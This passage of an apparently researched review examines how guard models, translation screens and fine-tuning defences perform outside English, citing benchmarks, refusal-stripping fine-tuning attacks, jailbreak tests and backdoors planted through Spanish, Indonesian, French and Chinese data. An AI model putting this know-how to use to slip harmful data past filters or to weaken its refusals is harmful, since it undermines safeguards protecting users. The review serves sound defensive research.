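They report the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that really are violations:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

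The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for seven of the guard models and the strongest general model in African languages.

| Model | Rules and conversation in English | English rules, African-language conversation | Both in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard (7B) | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| CultureGuard (8B) | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
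| DynaGuard (8B) | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 (671B, general) | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

Every model in the table except PolyGuard did worse in African languages than in English. Even gpt-oss-safeguard, which was nearly perfect in English, dropped sharply. Its larger version lost 43 points when both the rules and the conversation were in an African language, while the smaller one lost 19, so a bigger guard model is not always safer. Abdullahi and colleagues suspect that safety training fitted the larger version too closely to English, but they did not test this.

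The first four models in the table apply fixed categories of harm. A conversation can break a local rule without falling into any of those categories, which probably explains part of their low English scores. For these models, the change in score between languages is more informative than the score itself.

If half of the conversations break their rules, as the paired design implies, Llama Guard 3's F1 score of 37.6 means that it missed more than half of the violations in African languages. Its recall would be about 23% if it raised no false alarms, and about 46% if it flagged every harmless conversation.

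PolyGuard is presented as a moderation tool for 17 languages, and its scores barely differ between English and African languages. But it missed violations most often in English, so a small gap between languages can mean that a guard model is mediocre in all of them.

Misclassification rates also varied among the African languages. With everything translated, the rate was 24% for Swahili, 32% for Zulu, 42% for Luganda and 44% for Nyanja. The Luganda and Nyanja figures are uncertain because only 74 and 39 items, respectively, passed the translation filter. The filter also removed Tumbuka entirely, so the benchmark leaves out text that translates badly, which may be the hardest for guard models to process. Native speakers checked 20 items in each of four languages to set the threshold, but nobody checked any in the other six.

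### Guard models trained for more languages

Screening accuracy need not drop outside English. *CREST* (2025) describes a guard model trained on a few languages and tested on others. The model reached an F1 score of 83.91 on Assamese tests when trained only on Hindi, compared with 84.65 when trained on Assamese itself. A provider might therefore screen Assamese data well without Assamese training examples. But Assamese is closely related to Hindi, and the tests were translations of existing safety datasets, so the same may not hold for Hausa or Yoruba.

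Local data seems to help models screen for local harms. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* describes SEALGuard, a guard model for South-East Asian languages that was 48% more successful than Llama Guard at stopping harmful prompts, and LionGuard 2, a classifier built for Singapore's mix of languages that beat commercial moderation services across 17 benchmarks. In the LionGuard 2 project, adding directly translated training data made the classifier worse.

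Direct figures for recall are rarer. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) compares a guard model trained on Russian and English with four others on the Aya red-teaming prompts. The new model caught 95.2% of the harmful Russian prompts and 91.7% of the English ones. One of the other models caught 90.9% in English but 73.6% in Russian.

The new model's makers ran this comparison themselves and measured only recall, which does not count false alarms. Russian is among the best-supported languages, in class 4 of 5 on the Joshi scale, so the 17-point gap there suggests that gaps in smaller languages could be larger. The new model did worse than its rivals in English too, catching 91% of the prompts in another test where all four rivals caught 99%.

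Most benchmarks cannot establish how these models perform in smaller languages. In *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 benchmarks published between 2019 and 2026, 27 of them about safety. They conclude that most are still designed for high-resource settings dominated by English, and that the benchmarks often miss culture-specific harms.

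### Translating into English first

A provider can also translate the data into English and screen it with an English classifier. This is easier for training data than for a live conversation, because nobody is waiting for a reply.

The largest comparison, *Translate, then Detect* (2025) by researchers at Meta and two universities, tested translating comments into English before classifying them as toxic or not. It covered 17 languages and used ten collections of text that people had labelled for toxicity. It measured AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random toxic text a higher score than a random harmless one. The best combination of translator and English classifier beat the best original-language classifier in 13 of 16 languages when the original-language classifier had not been trained on similar data. Against classifiers trained on similar data, translation won in only three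 of seven languages.

The figure of 13 somewhat overstates the advantage of translation, because the researchers picked the best of many combinations for each language, and more combinations used translation than didn't. When they used one multilingual classifier throughout, translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages.

Translation helped most in languages with plenty of text online and a good translation system. A provider therefore gains least from it in languages such as Amharic, where its own classifiers are also likely to be weak. But in six of seven low-resource languages, Llama-3.1-8B, acting as the judge, classified text more accurately after translation into English than in the original.

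Language models used as translators also sometimes refused to translate toxic text. If a screening system passes the refusal to the English classifier, the classifier scores a polite English sentence instead of the customer's data. Further training on translation examples lowered the refusal rate in every language and eliminated refusals in a hand-checked sample. The training also improved the classification of toxic text in 11 of 17 languages, mostly the high-resource ones.

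Translation can also hide or add toxic content, especially in dialects and in text that mixes languages, according to *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026).

These results may not apply to harmful training data. A classifier can detect an insult even in a clumsy translation, but harmful instructions often contain no insults.

### A simple classifier in ten languages

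Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, tested a much smaller classifier on answers from language models. They sent 200 harmful requests to six models in ten languages, including English, Chinese, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. GPT-4o labelled each answer as safe, unsafe or invalid, and native speakers checked a sample of the labels in every language except Swahili.

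The classifier adds one or two layers to a pretrained model that turns text into numbers. Atil and colleagues trained it only on Qwen2.5-7B's answers to plain requests and counted invalid answers as unsafe. They then tried 18 versions. The table gives the best version's results on each test set.

| Answers tested | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, plain requests | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
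| Five other models, plain requests | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| All six models, requests rewritten as logic | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| All six models, adversarial prompts | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The last two rows cover answers to jailbreaks. The classifier was not trained on any of these answers but still caught most of the unsafe ones. The researchers call it effective on this basis.

In the second row, the classifier still caught 89% of the unsafe answers, but 45% of the answers it flagged were safe. Unsafe answers are rarer when the requests are plain, so even a modest rate of false alarms lowers the precision. Screening ordinary customers' data would raise the same problem, because very few of their examples are harmful.

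The design also made the task easier than it would be in practice. The test answers were responses to the same 200 requests as the training answers, and the researchers chose the best of 18 versions after seeing the test results. The training data appears to have covered all ten languages, so the study does not show how well the classifier would work in other languages. The languages in which it did best and worst changed from version to version.

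### Harmful prompts and harmful training sets

Guard-model benchmarks measure whether a filter recognises a harmful prompt, conversation or answer in a given language, not whether it would stop a harmful training set in that language. Harm may be easier to see in a training example, which contains an answer as well as a request, and a provider can combine weak signals from the many examples in a file. But the provider also needs a rule for how many flagged examples are too many, and none of the benchmarks tests such a rule.

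None of the studies by Abdullahi, Atil and their colleagues screened a harmful fine-tuning set in a language other than English, and neither did *CREST* or *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*. A study by He and colleagues trained models on poisoned French and Chinese data through OpenAI's service, but it planted polite refusals, which a filter for harmful content would not be expected to flag. These are only a few of the many studies of guard models, so another study may have tested this.

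A useful multilingual test would run current screens on the same harmful examples in several languages, along with an equally large set of harmless examples in each. It would report how many examples each screen flagged and how many files it rejected.

Hawkins and colleagues weakened some models' refusals using only harmless examples, which even a perfect filter for harmful content would let through. Testing the tuned model covers this case without requiring the provider to recognise anything in the training data. An English test would probably have exposed all of Poppi and colleagues' attacks, because each one raised the violation rate in English.

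Testing only in English can miss damage, as it would have for Gemma-3-4B after training on harmless Portuguese examples. A provider that has the training file can see which language the examples are in and test the tuned model in that language as well as in English.

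## Tests of defences against harmful fine-tuning outside English

Screening tries to keep harmful examples out of the training data. Other defences assume that some will get in and try to preserve or restore the model's refusals. A defender can harden a model before release, restrict how fine-tuning changes its weights, or repair the weights afterwards. To restrict or repair, the defender must control the fine-tuned copy, as a hosted service does. A developer who publishes a model's weights can only harden it before release.

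The defender chooses the language of the examples of safe behaviour and of any harmful examples the defence is trained against. The attacker chooses the language of the attack data, and the tester chooses the language of the prompts. If all of these are in English, the defence may still work in Bengali, but the test cannot show that it does.

### Hardening a model before release

TAR, a method of tamper-resistant training by Tamirisa and colleagues, rehearses fine-tuning attacks while the developers still have the model. They copy the model, run a simulated attack on the copy and measure how much safe behaviour is left. They then adjust the original so that the same attack would do less damage, and repeat this with many attacks. In simplified form, the training looks for weights θ that solve

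$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{A}\left[L_{\text{safe}}(A(\theta))\right] + \mu\, L_{\text{useful}}(\theta)$$

Here *A*(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack *A*. The first term is low if the attacked model still behaves safely, the second is low if the unattacked model keeps its ordinary abilities, and μ sets the balance between the two terms.

The simulated attacks need harmful data, and the first term needs examples of safe behaviour. If both are in English, the model has been trained only against English attacks, and fine-tuning on harmful Bengali examples could change weights that this training left unprotected.

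Hossain and colleagues seem to have come closest to testing such defences outside English. They attacked 21 open-weight models with harmful French examples, among other methods. Five of the models were hardened versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one of them trained with TAR. Under the most effective attack, TAR lowered the harm score from 0.88 to 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 18% on the MMLU-Pro exam, against about 45% for the original. Eight points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers.

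CRL, a defence that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful content, kept the model's exam score and gave some protection against harmless fine-tuning. After that fine-tuning, the average harm score was 0.26 with CRL and 0.35 without it. CRL gave almost no protection against malicious attacks. Averaged over all of them, including the French one, the harm score was 0.85 with or without CRL.

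Hossain and colleagues also applied seven hardening methods themselves to three models. Four of the methods changed the average harm score by at most 0.04 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others cut the Llama models' exam scores to between 7% and 9% and still left harm scores of at least 0.70. TAR lowered the average harm score from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

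The harmful test prompts were in English, so the French attack tests only whether a hardened model resists attack data in another language. The results cannot establish this, because most of the defences also failed against English attack data.

### Restricting the update

Safe LoRA, which Hsu and colleagues published in 2024, keeps only the part of a fine-tuning update that lies in a "safety subspace", the set of directions in which safety training moved the weights. To find it, the defender subtracts the weights of an unaligned version of the model from those of the aligned version. The defender then projects the update ΔW of a layer onto that subspace:

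$$\Delta W' = P\,\Delta W$$

For example, suppose safety training moved two weights along the direction (1, 0) and a customer's fine-tuning would move them by (3, 4). The projection keeps (3, 0) and discards (0, 4). The discarded part may include some of what the customer wanted the model to learn, so the defender projects only in layers whose update lies mostly outside the subspace.

Safe LoRA needs no harmful or safe examples, so its protection depends on language only through the model's original safety training. If that training was mostly in English, Safe LoRA's subspace protects Swahili refusals only to the extent that they depend on the same directions as English refusals. The published tests used English prompts.

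In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (October 2026), Kim, Won and colleagues propose a defence that restricts the training itself. They argue that freezing individual weights protects safety poorly because the relevant information is spread over many of them. For example, if a refusal depends on the sum of two weights, freezing one still lets training change the sum through the other. If the model's weights are rewritten so that one number holds the sum and another the difference, freezing the first number keeps the sum fixed.

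Their method, WSR-Tune, does this for whole weight matrices. It has four steps:

1. Run harmful prompts paired with refusals through the model and record the activations that enter each layer.
2. Find the directions in which these activations vary most, and rewrite the layer's weights in terms of those directions.
3. Score each rewritten weight by how strongly the loss on the refusals depends on it.
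4. Freeze the highest-scoring 10% and train the rest on the customer's task.

After ordinary fine-tuning, a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B answered an average of 53.8% of harmful prompts across plain requests and three kinds of jailbreak. Freezing 10% of the original weights lowered the average to 34.0%, and freezing 50% lowered it to 18.4%. Freezing 10% of the rewritten weights lowered it to 14.7%.

In the main comparison, Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on school maths problems. WSR-Tune lowered the rate of successful attacks from 20.8% to 6.9%, while accuracy on the maths problems fell from 41.2% to 39.0%. On Gemma-2-9B, the attack rate fell only from 5.4% to 5.0%, because ordinary fine-tuning had done little damage to the model's safety.

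The refusals, maths problems and harmful test prompts in these experiments are all in English, and the customer's data is harmless, so the results concern accidental damage in English. If harmful Swahili prompts activate different directions from English ones, the frozen weights may not protect Swahili refusals. A multilingual test would also need a different main measure, because the current one counts an attack as successful unless the answer begins with a phrase from a fixed list of refusals. An English list would count every Swahili refusal as a successful attack. Kim and colleagues also repeated their evaluation with a guard model, which avoids this problem.

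### Repairing the model afterwards

Bhardwaj, Anh and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, proposed RESTA, which adds a "safety vector" to the weights of a finished model. They could have calculated this vector as the difference between a model before and after safety training, but developers usually train for helpfulness at the same time, so the difference would contain both. Instead, they removed the refusals from a copy of the aligned model by training it on 100 harmful questions with answers, and subtracted the copy from the original:

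$$\delta_{\text{safe}} = \theta_{\text{aligned}} - \theta_{\text{unaligned}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_{\text{tuned}} + \gamma\,\delta_{\text{safe}}$$

They set γ, the strength of the repair, to 0.5. In an invented model with two weights, the aligned version is (1.0, 2.0) and the unaligned copy is (0.6, 2.0), so the safety vector is the difference, (0.4, 0). If a customer's fine-tuning produces (0.7, 2.5), adding half the safety vector gives (0.9, 2.5), which reverses most of the drop in the first weight and keeps the customer's change to the second.

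Bhardwaj and colleagues used English questions for the safety vector, but they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmless instructions in Chinese and Hindi as well as English. They mixed the Chinese and Hindi data with an equal amount of English. To test the models, they used 550 harmful questions, which a language model translated into Chinese and Vietnamese and a proficient speaker corrected. GPT-4 judged the answers. The table gives the share of harmful answers for models tuned with LoRA. The last column, calculated from the others, shows how much of the rise the repair removed.

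| Fine-tuning data | Test questions | Original model | After fine-tuning | After repair | Part of the rise removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 2.2% | 33.2% | 13.5% | 63% |
| English | Vietnamese | 10.2% | 53.8% | 29.5% | 56% |
| English | Chinese | 15.3% | 54.6% | 36.7% | 46% |
| Chinese and English | English | 2.2% | 36.0% | 15.0% | 62% |
| Chinese and English | Vietnamese | 10.2% | 53.4% | 25.3% | 65% |
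| Chinese and English | Chinese | 15.3% | 55.7% | 38.9% | 42% |

The English safety vector helped in all three languages, but the model still gave harmful answers to more than a third of the Chinese questions. The vector helped least in Chinese, even when the fine-tuning data was partly Chinese. With 550 questions, sampling error is about four points in either direction, so the smaller benefit in Chinese is probably real, but the differences between English and Vietnamese in the table may be due to chance.

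The gap between English and Vietnamese is clearer with full fine-tuning, where the repair removed 77% to 82% of the rise in English and about 60% in Vietnamese. The paper's Chinese figures for repaired models after full fine-tuning match the Vietnamese LoRA figures to the second decimal place, probably because of a copying error, so they can't be used in this comparison.

The repair preserved most of what the models had learned. Chinese fine-tuning with LoRA raised accuracy on a Chinese reasoning test from 61.4% to 65.0%, and the repair lowered it to 64.2%. Later comparisons were less favourable to RESTA. *A safety realignment framework via subspace-oriented model fusion for large language models* (2024), which describes another repair method and also uses models tuned on Chinese and Hindi, reports that RESTA substantially reduced mathematical ability. In Kim and colleagues' tests, RESTA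 halved the rate of successful attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat but did not lower it on the 13-billion-weight version.

### How far testing reaches beyond English

In a 2025 paper, Poppi and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, "all existing work has only focused on English" in defending against fine-tuning attacks, citing Safe LoRA and TAR among their examples. RESTA, which Bhardwaj and colleagues had already tested with Chinese and Vietnamese prompts, is only a partial exception because they used it to repair safety damage from fine-tuning on harmless data.

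Hossain and colleagues have attacked hardened models with harmful French data. Shin and Hwang tested a repair method on models adapted to Korean, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu with harmless data. They copied the layers most important for safety from a safety-aligned model into the adapted models. According to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, this made the models safer on MultiJail and preserved their general abilities. But no published test appears to combine a defended model, harmful attack data in a low-resource language and test prompts in several languages.

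The gap in testing these defences outside English is part of a wider gap in safety research. In their survey, Yong and colleagues counted 118 English-only safety papers for 2024, and they also give figures for earlier years.

| Year | English only | Other languages or several | English-only share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| 2021 | 8 | 3 | 73% |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 | 85% |
| 2023 | 26 | 8 | 76% |
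| 2024 | 118 | 35 | 77% |

Yong and colleagues stress that the gap widened from 5 papers in 2020 to 83 in 2024, but the English-only share of papers was almost the same in 2023 and 2024, so research on other languages has grown about as fast as English research. They found that researchers studied English nearly ten times as often as Chinese, the next most common language. Afrikaans appeared in only one paper, which covered about 30 languages. English-only work dominated every topic, most of all safety training and jailbreaks.

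The survey covers only computational linguistics venues, which its authors chose because they expected the most linguistic variety there. The English share may be higher at general machine learning conferences, where many defences against harmful fine-tuning appear.

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, the August 2026 review, cannot be used to update these percentages because it excluded purely English work. It started with about 1,500 records, had about 1,300 after removing duplicates, and ended with 50 studies. The training methods and weight edits it describes mostly aim to make models safer in low-resource languages, and it discusses fine-tuning as a source of risk.

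### Defences against backdoors in twelve languages

The widest multilingual tests of defences deal with backdoors rather than lost refusals. He et al. planted backdoors in BLOOM through Spanish and Indonesian data, applied four existing defences and measured how often the backdoors still worked in twelve languages. The table gives the averages across languages, with standard deviations in brackets.

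| Defence | Hostile sentence | Refusal in English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% (43.9) | 74.7% (34.6) |
| ONION | 51.9% (42.4) | 63.0% (33.7) |
| Clean fine-tuning | 53.9% (41.5) | 71.4% (35.0) |
| BEEAR | 54.7% (44.6) | 53.0% (39.0) |
| CleanGen | 0.0% (0.0) | 1.0% (2.8) |

ONION removes words that look out of place from the prompt. Clean fine-tuning trains the model further on clean data. Both clean fine-tuning and BEEAR need access to the weights. BEEAR reduced the planted refusals more than it reduced the hostile sentence. None of the three defences came close to removing either backdoor.

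The standard deviations are large, so an average is a poor guide to any one language. Some languages had almost no backdoor to remove. In German, for example, the hostile sentence never appeared even without a defence.

CleanGen uses a second, clean model to guide the suspect model's output. An average and standard deviation of zero imply that it eliminated the hostile sentence in every language. He et al. consider it impractical because a defender would usually take the second model from a public source and could not be sure that it was clean. When they used a backdoored model as the reference, the output tended to show that model's planted behaviour.

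Only ONION could be tested on GPT-4o, because the other defences need the model's weights. With ONION, the planted refusals still appeared in 89.3% of cases after French poisoning and 82.9% after Chinese poisoning, compared with more than 99% without it.

### What shared safety weights would predict

Poppi and colleagues recommend that future defences strengthen the weights that several languages share for safety. How well this would work depends on how much the languages share. Let $D_\ell$ be the rise in the violation rate in language ℓ after an attack on an undefended model. Let $s_\ell$ be the part of that rise that comes from damage to weights on which English refusals also depend, and let *e* be the part of this damage that an English defence prevents. If the defence does nothing else, the remaining rise is

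$$R_\ell = D_\ell\,(1 - e\, s_\ell)$$

If languages share their safety weights fully, $s_\ell$ is 1 everywhere, and the defence removes the same proportion of the damage in every language. If they share them only partly, the defence removes less of the damage in languages where $s_\ell$ is smaller. Suppose an attack raises violations by 50 points and a defence prevents 80% of the shared damage. With full sharing, the rise shrinks to 10 points in every language. In a language where $s_\ell$ is 0.5, it is still 30 points.

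The gap should be widest in low-resource languages if these share the least with English, which is plausible but uncertain. A low violation rate in these languages could also come from the model writing poorly in them, so it is more useful to compare the proportion of the rise in violation rate that a defence removes in each language. The formula also assumes that the attack cannot weaken refusals through other weights, but it did so when Poppi and colleagues froze the shared ones.

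The RESTA results fit partial sharing better. If $s_\ell$ is 1 for English, the LoRA figures imply about 0.7 for Chinese and between 0.9 and 1.05 for Vietnamese. The formula does not allow values above 1, so the 1.05 gives a rough idea of the noise. Full fine-tuning implies about 0.75 for Vietnamese. These results do not support the idea that the gap grows as resources shrink, because Chinese has more resources than Vietnamese but gained less. They also come from one model and harmless fine-tuning data, and neither language is low-resource. A stronger repair might have narrowed the difference.

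Soteria, a method covered in the August 2026 review, also suggests partial sharing between languages. It finds the attention heads (components that pass information between words) responsible for harmful output in a particular language and changes only those. The review reports large reductions in policy violations, including in low-resource languages. This shows some parts of a model matter more for harm in one language than in others, though Soteria was not designed to resist fine-tuning attacks.

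Most of the hardening results do not test either prediction. A defence that fails in English has an *e* near zero, so the formula predicts failure in every language, whatever the languages share. CleanGen worked in all twelve languages, but it relies on a clean second model and does not protect safety weights.

### An experiment to separate the predictions

The experiment would have to start with a defence that works in English. Hossain and colleagues found one candidate, a tuned version of the hardening method Booster. It lowered Qwen3-8B's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 against a weakened version of their attack, which was shorter and used mostly harmless data. It failed against the full attack, so the experiment would have to use the weaker one.

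Researchers would harden three copies of the same model with the same number of safety examples, one in English, one in Swahili and one in a mixture of both. They would then attack each copy, and an undefended one, with the same harmful examples in English, Bengali and Swahili. Further copies trained on harmless examples in each language would show how much of the damage comes from fine-tuning itself. The test prompts would cover all three languages and a fourth that is absent from the training, and the judges would label nonsensical answers separately from refusals. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* makes the related recommendation that researchers test multilingual methods for reducing toxicity both after further fine-tuning and on English prompts.

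If the English defence removed about the same proportion of the damage in every test language, whatever the language of the attack, that would be strong evidence for full sharing. Under partial sharing, the English defence should protect English well and Swahili poorly, while the Swahili defence should do better in Swahili. The test needs the Swahili defence because the English defence could also fail in Swahili if the method simply does not work in that language. If both defences failed in Swahili, the more likely cause would be that the model knows too little Swahili to learn from the safety examples.
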